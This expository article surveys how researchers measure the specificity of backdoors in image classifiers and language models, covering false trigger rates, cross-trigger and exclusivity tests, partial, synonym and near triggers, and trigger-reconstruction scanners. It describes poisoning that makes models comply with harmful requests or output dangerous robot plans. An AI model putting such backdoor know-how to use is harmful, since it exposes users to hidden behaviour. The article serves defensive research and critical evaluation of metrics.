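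In the same tests, the target behaviour appeared on 0% to 4% of clean prompts in seven settings and on 18% in the eighth, where the target was compliance with harmful requests. The paper attributes the 18% to the model's existing tendency to comply rather than to the trojan. A false activation rate needs a clean-model baseline, just as an ASR does. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), clean models never produced the target behaviour on any of the ASR tests, so the few cases where poisoned models produced it on clean prompts can reasonably be attributed to the poison. These cases occurred only before the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They made up at most 0.02% of single responses, though up to 0.7% of prompts produced at least one in 32 tries.

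The result also depends on which behaviour one counts. *AGENTQ* (2026) studies trojans that take effect once someone compresses an agent's model to save memory. On clean inputs, the agents never called the attacker's tool, but they passed altered details to a tool at an average rate of about 9% and a maximum of 13%. The paper describes the trojan as "silent on normal traffic", which fits the first result much better than the second. Some of the 9% may be ordinary mistakes that a clean model would also make, but confirming this would require measuring a clean model's rate.

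### Capability tests as a substitute for clean accuracy

A general language model has no single clean accuracy because people use it for so many tasks, so researchers use standard capability tests instead. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) adds ARC, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

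Such tests can reveal damage only if the clean model scores well above chance. *Winter Soldier* (2025) compares clean and poisoned models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on six tests. Their MMLU scores all lie between 23.9% and 25.9%, and guessing would score 25% on its four-option questions, so a trojan could hardly have lowered them. On the other tests, the poisoned models scored up to 2.4 points above or below the clean ones, with no clear pattern.

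Zhang and Pei used MT-Bench, in which a language model grades open-ended conversations out of ten. Each of their three trojaned models scored 0.07 lower than the original model, for example 7.82 instead of 7.89. The standard deviation between runs was 0.03 to 0.06, so the drop would be hard to see in any one model, but it is probably real because it is the same in all three. The trojan may not be the cause, however, since further training the original models on clean examples might have lowered their scores as much.

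Capability tests are poor at finding false activations. If false activations affect 0.3% of answers, an exam score falls by at most 0.3 points, which is within the noise. If a false activation makes an agent leak the user's data but still answer correctly, the score doesn't fall at all. The trojans in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* make a model express an opinion chosen by the attacker, and it could do so in ordinary conversations without getting any MMLU questions wrong.

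### Normal on clean inputs, abnormal on wrong triggers

Better tests on clean inputs would catch more false activations, but they wouldn't measure specificity. According to *论文阅读笔记*, earlier work assumed that a trojan was highly specific if it left clean accuracy unchanged, and Mazeika and colleagues extended the idea of specificity to unintended triggers. The earlier assumption fails because a clean test set contains no triggers, intended or unintended, so version D of the traffic-sign classifier would pass. The competition's page *Tracks* notes that randomly chosen triggers quite often activate trojans that lack specificity.

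The less specific variant of Souly and colleagues' German-switching model is a milder case. Its near-trigger accuracy had fallen, but it quickly returned to almost 100% when they continued training the model on clean text. Clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the fall or the recovery.

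## Specificity in image classifiers: measuring the response to wrong triggers

To measure specificity, meaning normal behaviour under a wrong trigger, a tester inserts some trigger t′ other than the chosen trigger t into clean inputs and looks at f(h(x, t′)). One way to report the result is as the accuracy with a wrong trigger:

P(f(h(x, t′)) = y)

Another is the false trigger rate, the share of inputs from outside the target class that the wrong trigger sends to the target label:

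P(f(h(x, t′)) = y_t)

Chen and colleagues' "attack success rate with a wrong key" is a false trigger rate. This rate and the model's accuracy with a wrong trigger need not add up to 100%, because the model may also choose a label that is neither correct nor the target. Suppose a tester puts a wrong sticker on 1,000 pictures from outside the target class, and the model labels 880 correctly, gives 50 the target label and gives the other 70 various other wrong labels. Its accuracy with the wrong sticker is 88% and its false trigger rate is 5%. The trojan may explain the 50 errors, but probably not the other 70.

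### How much depends on the triggers tried

"Any trigger other than t" covers patterns ranging from a copy of t with one changed pixel to one that has nothing in common with t. Nobody can try them all, so specificity is always measured on a particular set of wrong triggers.

*Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of trigger set matters. It studies trojans that respond to many triggers, the opposite of specific trojans, but its measures work for both. The family ASR is the average ASR over a set of triggers not used in training. The trigger generalization gap, which is large for a specific trojan, is the ASR of the training trigger minus the family ASR, or zero if the family ASR is higher.

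In one trojaned CIFAR-10 classifier, the training trigger had an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.5%. Random variations from the same narrow family of patterns averaged 75.0%, a gap of 24.5 points, while variations from outside the family averaged 10.1%, a gap of 89.4 points. A tester who tried only variations from outside the family would therefore report that the trojan was highly specific.

The true response to the outside patterns was probably close to zero. Feng and colleagues define their test set as pictures from outside the target class, but the measured response of 10.1% is about what a trigger with no effect would score on ten classes if the test set included target-class pictures.

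The related triggers also differed widely from one another, with a standard deviation of 9.9 points, so the number of triggers in a test matters as much as the number of pictures. Suppose someone tries ten wrong triggers on 10,000 pictures each and none works. At 95% confidence, up to 26% of the triggers in the set they came from could still work (1 − 0.05^(1/10)).

### What counts as normal

A wrong trigger, like the true one, can confuse even a model that has no trojan. According to *论文阅读笔记*, earlier work required a trojaned network to give the correct label despite the wrong trigger. Mazeika and colleagues objected that clean networks don't behave normally on such images either. Their paper therefore compares the trojaned network's output, f(h(x, t′)), with a clean network's output on the same input, g(h(x, t′)).

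In the sticker example, a clean model might label 915 of the 1,000 pictures correctly, give 10 the target label and mislabel 75 in other ways. The trojaned model fails on 120 pictures by the correct-label standard. It gives the target label to 40 more pictures than the clean model does and makes about as many other mistakes, so the trojan accounts for roughly 40 of the 120 errors.

The comparison works best if the two networks are closely related. Two networks trained separately disagree on some pictures by chance, and a picture-by-picture comparison would attribute those disagreements to the trojan. Mazeika and colleagues trained each trojaned network starting from a clean one, which they could then compare it with.

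### Other triggers from the same distribution

For the Trojan Detection Challenge, Mazeika and colleagues drew all trigger patterns at random. Each pixel of a patch was either 0 or 1, and the patches differed in size and location from one network to the next. For a trigger that covered the whole picture, they drew a brightness between 0 and 1 for every pixel and colour. Further draws from the same distribution are an obvious choice of wrong trigger. They are easy to reproduce, and they suit a defender who knows what kind of trigger the attacker uses but not which one. (One of the detectors in the competition works by trying such triggers.)

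However, random draws rarely test near copies of the true trigger. If each pixel in a 5×5 patch is equally likely to be black or white, a random patch matches the true trigger on half of its 25 pixels on average, and only about one in 500 matches it on 20 or more. A trojan could therefore stay inactive on nearly all random patches and still activate on most copies of the trigger with two or three wrong pixels.

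A random patch may fail to activate a trojan because of its position rather than its pattern. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) tests the two effects separately. In one experiment, the researchers moved the training pattern around the image and recorded the ASR at each position, and in another they kept the position and changed the pattern. The ASR was sensitive to both, although they found no exact rule for how it depends on the pattern, because patterns can change in so many ways. An ordinary trojan therefore doesn't respond to every patch. But a test that varies position and pattern together could overstate its specificity, since the model might respond to many wrong patterns in the correct position.

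### Another picture's trigger

Some attacks generate a different trigger τ(x) for each picture x. The natural wrong trigger for x is τ(x′), the trigger made for another picture x′.

Nguyen and Tran (2020) introduced the cross-trigger test in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*. They insert one picture's trigger into another picture and measure how often the network still labels the second picture correctly.

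| Dataset | Accuracy on clean pictures | ASR with the picture's own trigger | Accuracy with another picture's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.54% | 99.54% | 95.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.65% | 99.32% | 88.16% |
| German traffic signs | 99.27% | 99.84% | 96.80% |

On CIFAR-10, the network mislabelled 11.84% of pictures that carried another picture's trigger. It already mislabelled 5.35% of clean pictures, so the wrong trigger added about 6.5 percentage points. Cross-trigger accuracy doesn't show which wrong label the network gave, so some of these extra errors may come from ordinary damage to the picture.

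Nguyen and Tran also trained a version of the CIFAR-10 network without any examples of mismatched triggers. It did as well as the original on clean pictures and on pictures with their own triggers, but its cross-trigger accuracy was only about 10%, so a trigger made for one picture also worked on others. With ten equally common classes, 10% is what one would expect if every trigger sent every picture to the target label, because only pictures already in that class would be classified correctly.

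Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, ran the same kind of test but reported the ASR instead of the accuracy. In their attack, usually called ISSBA, a neural network hides a short text string in each picture as nearly invisible noise that differs from picture to picture. On 200 classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the ASR was 99.5% with a picture's own noise and 23.3% with another picture's. On photographs of 100 celebrities, it was 100% with a picture's own noise and 98.1% with another's. Clean models had rates of 0.0% and 0.1% respectively, so nearly all of this response was due to the trojan.

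Li and colleagues suggest that the noise carries over between faces because facial features are so similar. This is plausible, since they had aligned and cropped the faces, but they left the question to future work.

The face result also shows that a "sample-specific" attack need not be specific. Li and colleagues call an attack sample-specific if every picture gets a different trigger. Nguyen and Tran's definition also requires that one picture's trigger not work on another. The attack on faces meets the first definition but clearly fails the second.

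### Altered copies of the true trigger

Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *BELT*, start from the true trigger and ask how far one can alter it before it stops working. They write an altered trigger as t′ = t + δ, where δ lists the change to each pixel value. The size of the alteration, ‖δ‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Their measure, exclusivity, is

Excl = 1 − (‖δ_max‖ / ‖δ_b‖)^((t_max − t_min) · √N)

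where

- δ_max is the largest alteration with which the trigger still works
- δ_b is the largest alteration possible, which moves every pixel value to the far end of its range
- t_min and t_max are the lowest and highest values that the trigger's pixels may take
- N is the number of pixels in the trigger

Suppose a trigger consists of two pixels with the values 0.2 and 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first pixel can rise by at most 0.8 and the second can fall by at most 0.7, so the largest possible change has size √(0.8² + 0.7²), or 1.06. If the largest change that still works has size 0.8, the ratio is 0.75. The exponent is 1 × √2, or 1.41, so the exclusivity is 1 − 0.75^1.41, or about 33%. Exclusivity runs from 0%, where the trigger still works after the largest possible change, to 100%, where any change breaks it.

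Qiu and colleagues averaged this figure over 100 triggered pictures. They measured it for four existing attacks on three datasets, using a different type of network for each dataset. The pictures are 64×64 pixels in TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, and 32×32 pixels in the other two datasets.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (a small patch) | 0.00% | 0.00% | 34.01% |
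| Blended (a faint Hello Kitty) | 0.99% | 3.92% | 29.27% |
| Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack | 6.18% | 14.84% | 38.19% |
| ISSBA (invisible noise) | 21.98% | 23.34% | 43.00% |

All twelve trojans had an ASR above 99%, so these differences don't show up in the ASR. An attack's exclusivity can also vary by dataset. The same patch attack scored 0.00% on two datasets and 34.01% on the third.

An exclusivity score reflects the most distant alteration of the trigger that still works on each picture, so a score of 22% doesn't mean that 22% of altered copies fail. A trojan that ignored almost every altered copy but responded to one very distant pattern would score close to 0%. The test also changes only the trigger's pixel values, not its position. The BadNets score of 0.00% is therefore compatible with the finding in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* that ordinary trojans are sensitive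 to the trigger's position and appearance.

Two measures of specificity can give very different results for the input-aware attack. On CIFAR-10 it had a cross-trigger accuracy of 88.16% but an exclusivity of only 6.18%. These figures come from different networks, since Qiu and colleagues trained their own version of the attack. But one network could easily produce both, because the cross-trigger test uses another picture's trigger, while exclusivity is measured by searching for altered triggers that work.

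### Problems with the exclusivity formula

Qiu and colleagues included the exponent because triggers differ in pixel count and range of values, but the exponent gives different scores to trojans that tolerate the same relative alteration. Their BadNets trigger is a 6×6 patch with values from 0 to 1, so its exponent is 1 × √36, or 6. The ISSBA noise covers all 32×32 pixels with values from about −0.05 to 0.05, so its exponent is 0.1 × 32, or 3.2. If the largest working alteration is 90% of the largest possible one for both trojans, the patch trojan scores 1 − 0.9^6, or 47%, and the noise trojan scores 1 − 0.9^3.2, or 29%. If the noise trojan tolerated only 85%, it would be more exact than the patch trojan but would still score lower, at 41%.

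This does not change the order of BadNets and ISSBA on CIFAR-10. The BadNets ratio there is 1, so its score is the same with any exponent. The ISSBA score of 21.98% corresponds to a ratio of about 0.925, which would score 37% with the patch's exponent, so the formula understates the difference between them.

Picture size matters when comparing datasets. TinyImageNet pictures are twice as wide and twice as high as CIFAR-10 pictures, which doubles the exponent for a trigger that covers the whole picture. For ISSBA, that alone would raise the exclusivity from 21.98% to about 39%. Most of the increase to 43.00% on TinyImageNet may therefore come from picture size rather than from a difference in how the networks respond.

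Qiu and colleagues give two reasons for ISSBA's high scores. The first is that its noise is too faint to alter much. This doesn't fit their formula, which already divides by the available range and gives a trigger with a narrow range a smaller exponent, and so a lower score. The second is that each ISSBA trigger is made for a particular picture. This is more plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the input-aware attack also makes a trigger for each picture and scores much lower.

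A more serious problem is that nobody knows how to calculate δ_max exactly. Qiu and colleagues estimate it by using optimisation to search for the largest alteration that keeps the target label. If the search gets stuck, the estimate is too small and the trojan looks more specific than it is.

Their own tests show how large this error can be. For the BadNets trojan on CIFAR-10, a simple version of the search stopped at an alteration of size 5.13, while the improved version reached 7.76. The reported exclusivity of 0.00% implies that 7.76 was the largest alteration possible. With the weaker search, the same trojan would have scored 1 − (5.13/7.76)^6, or about 92%. (The sizes imply that Qiu and colleagues count each pixel's three colour values separately. If N does so too, the exponent is 10.4 and the score would be 99%.)

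The weak search also made the ordinary trojan look more specific than two versions that Qiu and colleagues had trained to be more exclusive. It found alterations of 5.13 for the ordinary trojan and 6.19 and 6.09 for the others. With the improved search, the figures were 7.76 for the ordinary trojan and 6.68 and 6.36 for the others, which made the ordinary trojan the least specific of the three.

Even the improved search may miss larger alterations that work, so a high exclusivity score could result from a poor search. Low scores also need checking, because the published algorithm returns its last alteration without a final check that it still sets off the trojan. Qiu and colleagues also do not report a baseline for a clean model, although a search that can change every pixel of a patch might find a patch that fools a clean model too.

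### Why networks respond to wrong triggers

In ordinary poisoning, the network is trained on pictures without a trigger and pictures with t, but none with a wrong trigger. These examples fit both the rule "exactly this pattern means the target label" and the rule "any bright square in this corner means the target label", so they don't favour the narrower rule. For example, the version of Nguyen and Tran's network trained without mismatched triggers had a cross-trigger accuracy of about 10%. *LOTUS* (Cheng, 2024) describes an attack that divides pictures into groups and gives each group its own trigger. Ordinary poisoning was similarly not enough to make a trigger work only on its own group.

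The choice of trigger also makes networks more likely to respond to wrong triggers. Qiu and colleagues point out that attackers tend to pick strong, simple patterns because networks learn them easily and still recognise them when the picture is noisy. A network that recognises a trigger despite noise will also respond to many patterns that resemble it.

The network may learn something as crude as a colour. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) trained classifiers to tell pandas from aeroplanes, with a trojan that labelled pandas as aeroplanes when a 30×30-pixel patch was present. They then searched, without using the patch, for changes to panda pictures that would alter the classifier's answer. To make these changes interpretable, they used a version of the classifier that averages its answers over many noisy copies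 of a picture. The altered pictures contained dense spots of colour, mostly related to the trigger's colours.

Sun and colleagues cut out such spots, or made plain patches in the same colours, and used them as new triggers. Some worked at least as well as the original trigger. The same method did not break clean classifiers, so the response came from the trojan rather than a general weakness to odd patches. They conclude that poisoning creates many effective triggers, not just the one the attacker chose.

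This evidence has limits. A person picked out the spots by eye, and the researchers acknowledge that their own experience may have helped. The method is also meant for patches, not for triggers that cover the whole picture. When the trigger was random noise, the colours of the spots were not clearly related to it.

Feng and colleagues offer a more general explanation. An image classifier first converts a picture into a list of numbers, called its internal representation, and then uses this list to calculate a score for each label. The label with the highest score wins. After poisoning, pictures with the true trigger tend to form a cluster, meaning that their representations lie close together. Let γ be the target label's lead over the next-best label at the centre of this cluster, and let L be the most that any score can change per unit of distance. At a distance d from the centre, the target's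 score can have fallen by at most L·d, and a rival's can have risen by at most L·d. The target label is therefore certain to win as long as

d < γ / (2L)

For example, if γ = 6 and L = 1, every picture within a distance of 3 gets the target label. A wrong trigger works if it moves pictures into this zone, whatever the trigger looks like. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Feng and colleagues used a second model to select related patterns whose representations were close to those of the true trigger. The selected patterns had an average ASR of 93.5%, compared with 75.0% for the unselected ones.

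If this explanation is right, the number of changed pixels is a poor predictor of whether a trigger will work. Two patterns that look different may have nearly the same effect on the representation, and a small change to certain pixels may move a picture out of the zone. Exclusivity is a distance in pixel values, so it measures the size of the zone only indirectly.

But the formula can't predict which triggers will work, because Feng and colleagues do not estimate L for the whole network, and a picture outside the guaranteed zone may still get the target label. They also built their trojan to respond to many triggers. Most of the older attacks they tested lost more of their ASR than this one did when the trigger changed, so an ordinary trojan probably has a smaller zone.

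## Specificity in language models: partial, similar and accidental triggers

To test the specificity of a trojan in a language model, researchers insert a wrong word or phrase into a prompt and check whether the target behaviour appears. They can't reuse the image measures unchanged. Qiu and colleagues could measure how large a change an image trojan tolerates because pixel values can change by any amount, but words have no such scale. "Tell me earnestly" and "tell me solemnly" each differ by one word from the trigger "tell me seriously", yet in one trojaned model the first produced the target behaviour on 97% of inputs and the second on 16%.

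Text triggers also overlap with normal use. A stop sign is unlikely to carry a quarter of the attacker's sticker by chance, but when the trigger is an ordinary sentence, people often write parts of it. If a text trojan responds to parts of its trigger, users may set it off by accident, even when no defender is looking for it.

### Parts of a trigger sentence

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) introduced the false triggered rate (FTR) to measure this problem in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*. Later papers mostly call it the false trigger rate. For a single wrong phrase S, FTR(S) is the share of inputs from outside the target class that the model assigns to the target label when they contain S, the same quantity as for image classifiers. The FTR of a whole trigger is the average of FTR(S) over the parts of the trigger that people might really write. Yang and colleagues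 chose five parts for each trigger sentence.

One of their trojans was in a BERT classifier for film reviews. The results below show how often each of four inserted texts produced the target label.

| Inserted text | Clean model | Trojaned model |
|---|---|---|
| "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend" (the trigger) | 6.21% | 95.97% |
| "I have watched this movie with my friends" | 6.90% | 94.41% |
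| "I have watched this movie last weekend" | 6.70% | 92.65% |
| "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 5.77% | 39.59% |

The trojaned model's clean accuracy was 93.41%, against 93.46% for the clean model, so an accuracy test would not reveal the trojan. But a reviewer who mentioned seeing the film with friends would nearly always set it off.

Yang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the model's attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each word. In the trojaned model, most of the weight fell on the trigger sentence, and when only part of the sentence was present, that part still received a large total weight. They suggest that the trojan activates once enough trigger words are present. But the number of words can't be the only factor, because the seven-word part ending in "last weekend" activated the trojan more than twice as often as the nine-word part ending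 in "nearby cinema".

The choice of parts affects the score. The three parts in the table average 75.6%, while the published FTR for this trojan, based on five parts, is 63.85%. Yang and colleagues report that the average changes little once there are enough parts, and they consider five sufficient.

Across five datasets, the trigger sentences had FTRs between 55.23% and 99.23%, although every ASR was above 95%. An attack designed to need all of its trigger words had FTRs between 4.11% and 10.27%. Ordinary classification errors probably account for much of these remaining false triggers. On Amazon product reviews, for example, the FTR was 4.11%, and the clean model, which was 97.03% accurate, mislabeled about 3% of reviews.

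A tester could instead look for real reviews that already contain S. Yang and colleagues decided against this because a test set may contain very few such reviews, and because each phrase would then face different inputs. Inserting the phrase solves both problems, but the resulting rate says nothing about how often people use it. If the phrases rarely occur together, the rate of false activations in ordinary use is roughly

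Σ P(S occurs) × FTR(S)

where the sum runs over all phrases that can set off the trojan. Suppose one review in 1,000 contains the phrase about friends. It would then cause false activations in about 0.09% of reviews, far too few to notice in an accuracy test, despite an FTR of 94.41%.

Parts of a trigger don't always work this well. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, trained FLAN-T5-small, an 80-million-parameter language model, to call a negative review positive when it ended with "tell me seriously". On short film reviews, the full phrase had an ASR of 99.23%, while "seriously" alone had 20.94%. A model fine-tuned without poison gave the target answer on 9.87% of reviews with the full phrase. If it would do so about as often with "seriously" alone, the poisoning raised the single word's ASR by only about 11 percentage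 points.

Longer parts worked better, but their effect varied with the reviews. In a second model, the trigger was "Give your honest opinion."

| Inserted text | Short film reviews | Full-length film reviews | Restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full trigger | 100% | 100% | 99.98% |
| "Give your honest" | 90.68% | 46.52% | 50.45% |
| "honest opinion" | 87.94% | 32.98% | 38.24% |
| "Give your opinion" | 64.47% | 24.15% | 17.75% |

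The same trojan looks far more specific on full-length reviews than on short ones. This may be because a long review gives the model more evidence of the writer's real opinion, which a weakened trigger can't outweigh. A false trigger rate depends on the test texts as well as the trojan, and the difference between long and short reviews doesn't show up in the full trigger's ASR.

### Triggers that should need every word

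Some attackers split the trigger into several words and intend the trojan to activate only when all of them are present. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) put one trigger word in the instruction and another in the text it refers to. In their emotion-labelling task, the words were "instantly" in the instruction and "frankly" in the message, and the target label was "joy".

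Each of the two words can appear in the instruction, appear in the message, or be absent, which makes nine arrangements. One is the true trigger, one is a clean prompt, and the other seven are incomplete or misplaced triggers. Huang and colleagues report a separate FTR for each of these seven. The table gives the ASR and the highest of the seven FTRs for two sizes of LLaMA, a family of language models, at different shares of poisoned training data.

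| Poisoned share | 7 billion parameters: ASR | Highest FTR | 30 billion parameters: ASR | Highest FTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no trojan) | 16.50% | 2.97% | 16.07% | 1.78% |
| 1% | 28.10% | 16.73% | 50.77% | 39.38% |
| 3% | 100.00% | 2.06% | 96.53% | 2.93% |
| 5% | 98.30% | 0.71% | 50.27% | 0.87% |
| 10% | 99.93% | 1.74% | 100.00% | 1.19% |

More poisoned data usually came with a higher ASR and a lower FTR. With GPT-J, going from 1% to 3% poisoned data raised the ASR from 81.50% to 96.17%, and the FTR for the instruction word alone fell from 32.94% to 3.44%. But the larger LLaMA's ASR fell by nearly half between 3% and 5% before recovering. Huang and colleagues speculate that a model with very few poisoned examples learns to react to any of the trigger words. With somewhat more, it may learn too much from the counterexamples, which pair incomplete triggers with normal answers, and then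 ignore the full trigger as well. The counterexamples increased in step with the poisoned examples, so the table doesn't separate their effects on the FTR.

The ASR and FTR columns also cover different inputs. The FTR leaves out messages whose correct label is already "joy", but the ASR apparently includes them, which would explain an ASR of about 16% without any trojan. If about 16% of the test messages have that label, the smaller model's ASR of 28.10% corresponds to a success rate of roughly 15% on the rest. The word "frankly" alone had an FTR of 16.73% on those remaining messages, so the complete trigger probably worked no better than one of its words at a poisoned share of 1%.

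Reporting the rates separately can reveal that a model has learned a different trigger from the one its attacker intended. Huang and colleagues trained a version of the smaller LLaMA without counterexamples, and at a poisoned share of 10% its ASR was 100%. "Frankly" alone in the message set off the trojan on 99.96% of inputs, but "instantly" alone in the instruction did so on only 1.86%, about the same as in a clean model. The model had therefore learned to respond to "frankly" rather than to the two words together. Averaging all seven rates would give 69.6% and hide the difference between the two words.

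### Synonyms and lookalikes

A wrong trigger can also be complete but slightly different from the real one. Raghuram and colleagues replaced single words in their triggers with synonyms and again tested the models on short film reviews.

| True trigger | Replacement | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| "tell me seriously" | "tell me earnestly" | 97.48% |
| "tell me seriously" | "tell me sincerely" | 90.68% |
| "tell me seriously" | "tell me solemnly" | 16.34% |
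| "Give your honest opinion." | "Give your sincere opinion." | 99.78% |
| "Give your honest opinion." | "Give your truthful opinion." | 99.67% |
| "Give your honest opinion." | "Give your candid opinion." | 95.61% |

They conclude that the model represents such synonyms very similarly. This fits most of the results. However, they also count "solemnly" among the synonyms with a high ASR, even though the ASR they measured for it was not high.

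The first trojan rarely responds to "seriously" alone, but "Tell me earnestly" works almost as well as the real trigger, even though it lacks that word. The trojan seems to require both the frame "tell me" and a word with roughly the right meaning, so a test that only removes words from the trigger will overstate its specificity.

Souly and colleagues tested triggers that look similar to the true one. In their experiments a model either shows the target behaviour or doesn't, so near-trigger accuracy is 100% minus the false trigger rate for these similar triggers. Their clean accuracy is the share of prompts without a trigger on which the target behaviour does not appear.

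In their harmful-compliance experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful questions unless the trigger followed the question. They kept only questions that the original model refused, so its compliance rate on them should be close to zero. GPT-4o judged whether each answer complied. One model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, had an ASR of 96%, a clean accuracy of 100% and a near-trigger accuracy of 93%. It refused every harmful question without a trigger but complied with 7% of those with a near-trigger.

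This model had a clean accuracy of 100%, but it scored 75% on an easy science test, down from 95% for the original model. Clean accuracy as Souly and colleagues define it covers only the refusals, so it could not have shown this drop. The trojan probably did not cause the drop, since a model fine-tuned on the same number of examples without poison scored only 50%.

Near-trigger accuracy and ASR can change independently. During further training on clean text, the less specific German-switching model's near-trigger accuracy recovered while its ASR slowly fell, so the trojan became more specific and weaker.

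How much these figures show about specificity depends on how closely the near triggers resembled the true one, "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra". Souly and colleagues describe the near triggers only as "similar-looking but distinct", and neither the main text nor the appendices explain how they were made or how many were used. A near trigger might change one letter, omit a word or consist of three other Latin-looking words. A model could easily ignore three different words but still respond to a phrase with one letter changed. A near-trigger accuracy of 93% would therefore be impressive for one-letter changes but less so for entirely different words.

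Their best-known result, that 250 poisoned documents are enough at every model size, doesn't include a near-trigger test at all. The target behaviour there was gibberish, which they measured by perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words) w₁ to w_n, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(w_i | w_1, …, w_(i−1)))

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the average perplexities. They treated a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise at the end of training was above 200 for every size.

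This rise is an average, so unlike an ASR, it doesn't show how many prompts were affected. A rise of 200 could mean that every continuation became somewhat garbled, or that a fifth of them rose by 1,000 and the rest stayed normal. The comparison with untriggered prompts shows that the models still wrote coherent text without the trigger, but not whether they would also produce gibberish after a similar string.

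### Unrelated words

A trojan may respond even to words that have nothing in common with its trigger. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel et al., 2025) tested this in language models that plan a robot's actions. The model normally answers a request such as "make coffee" with a list of harmless steps, but adding any one of several trigger words makes it produce a dangerous plan. The paper's false trigger rate is the share of requests for which adding a word that is not a trigger also produces a dangerous plan.

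Two ways of choosing the triggers for GPT-2 Large, an older language model, were compared. One took triggers from earlier papers and filled the rest of the list at random. The other used an optimisation procedure.

| Number of triggers | How they chose the triggers | ASR of the weakest trigger | Clean accuracy | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | From earlier papers and at random | 86.7% | 97.1% | 71.6% |
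| 10 | By optimisation | 97.5% | 99.2% | 2.5% |
| 20 | From earlier papers and at random | 84.7% | 98.5% | 40.3% |
| 20 | By optimisation | 98.1% | 99.6% | 1.6% |

Clean accuracy here is the share of plans for ordinary requests that contain no harmful steps. The first model scores 97.1%, but adding a word that isn't a trigger activates its trojan in 71.6% of cases. It has learned something closer to a rule that any extra word is a trigger than a list of ten trigger words.

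Al Nahian and colleagues offer a similar explanation. Unrelated triggers have no common pattern, so the model may come to treat any word in the trigger's position as a trigger, whereas the optimised words share features that it can recognise. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the rate was lower with 20 unrelated triggers than with 10. If variety were the whole problem, more of it should have made the model less specific. The size of the gap may also depend partly on which words they tested, and they don't list them.

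Other trojans in language models also respond to words their attackers did not choose. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) tested alternative trigger words on models trojaned by several methods. It found that they could also produce harmful responses, and concludes that the working trigger in such a model is not unique. As with any jailbreaking trojan, this evidence is weaker the more often the untampered model complies with the same prompts.

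The same work found that moving the trigger within the prompt made little difference. Position mattered much more in Raghuram and colleagues' much smaller model, where the phrase "tell me seriously" was trained at the end of reviews. Its ASR fell from 99.23% there to 67.87% at the start and 35.20% at random positions. Huang and colleagues' results are closer to the first finding, since without counterexamples "frankly" worked almost as well in the instruction as in the message. Sensitivity to position therefore seems to vary with the model, the task and the training data, and testing wrong words at a single position can't measure it.

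### Approximate triggers and Microsoft's scanner

If many variations of a trigger work, a defender may not need the exact wording. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that tries to reconstruct triggers from a suspect language model, partly by getting the model to repeat poisoned examples it has memorised. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that such a scanner cannot assume anything about the trigger or the target behaviour.

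One of the study's three signs of a poisoned model, according to The Hacker News (2026), is that partial or approximate variations of the trigger, called "fuzzy" triggers, can still set off the trojan. Yang and colleagues and Raghuram and colleagues also found that some variations work. It is more useful for a defender to know how many work and how often, because in Raghuram and colleagues' tests on short film reviews, the success rates of variations ranged from about 10%, roughly what a clean model would score, to almost 100%.

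AI News points out that fuzzy triggers also make it harder to say when a scanner has succeeded. If the true trigger is "tell me seriously" and a scanner returns "tell me earnestly", an exact comparison would count this as a failure, even though the returned phrase sets off the trojan on 97.48% of short film reviews, which is enough to expose it. "Seriously" is part of the trigger, but a defender who tried it alone might see too little effect to be sure that the model has a trojan. A reconstructed trigger should therefore be judged by comparing its ASR on the suspect model with its ASR on a clean one, not by how many words it shares with the original.

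When the trigger is a meaning, shared words don't predict whether a prompt will set off the trojan. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studied a trojan that responds to prompts expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. To test the idea behind Microsoft's scanner, the researchers let the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the trojan, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire". That question would not set off the trojan, because it mentions Harry Potter without the obsessive tone. Deleting words or altering letters would test very little for a trigger of this kind, so a good near trigger would keep either the subject or the tone and change the other.

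### One name for several rates

The results above include several quantities called a false trigger rate, and other papers use the name for yet more.

| Source | Name of the measure | What the tester adds to the input |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | False triggered rate | Parts of the trigger sentence |
| Huang and colleagues | False triggered rate | Trigger words that are incomplete or in the wrong place |
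| Al Nahian and colleagues | False trigger rate | Words that are not triggers |
| *Chain-of-Trigger* | False-trigger rate | Part of a trigger, during an agent's run |
| *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* | False trigger rate | Nothing |
| *TrojanWorld* | False-trigger rate | Nothing |
| Souly and colleagues | Near-trigger accuracy (high is specific) | Triggers that look similar |

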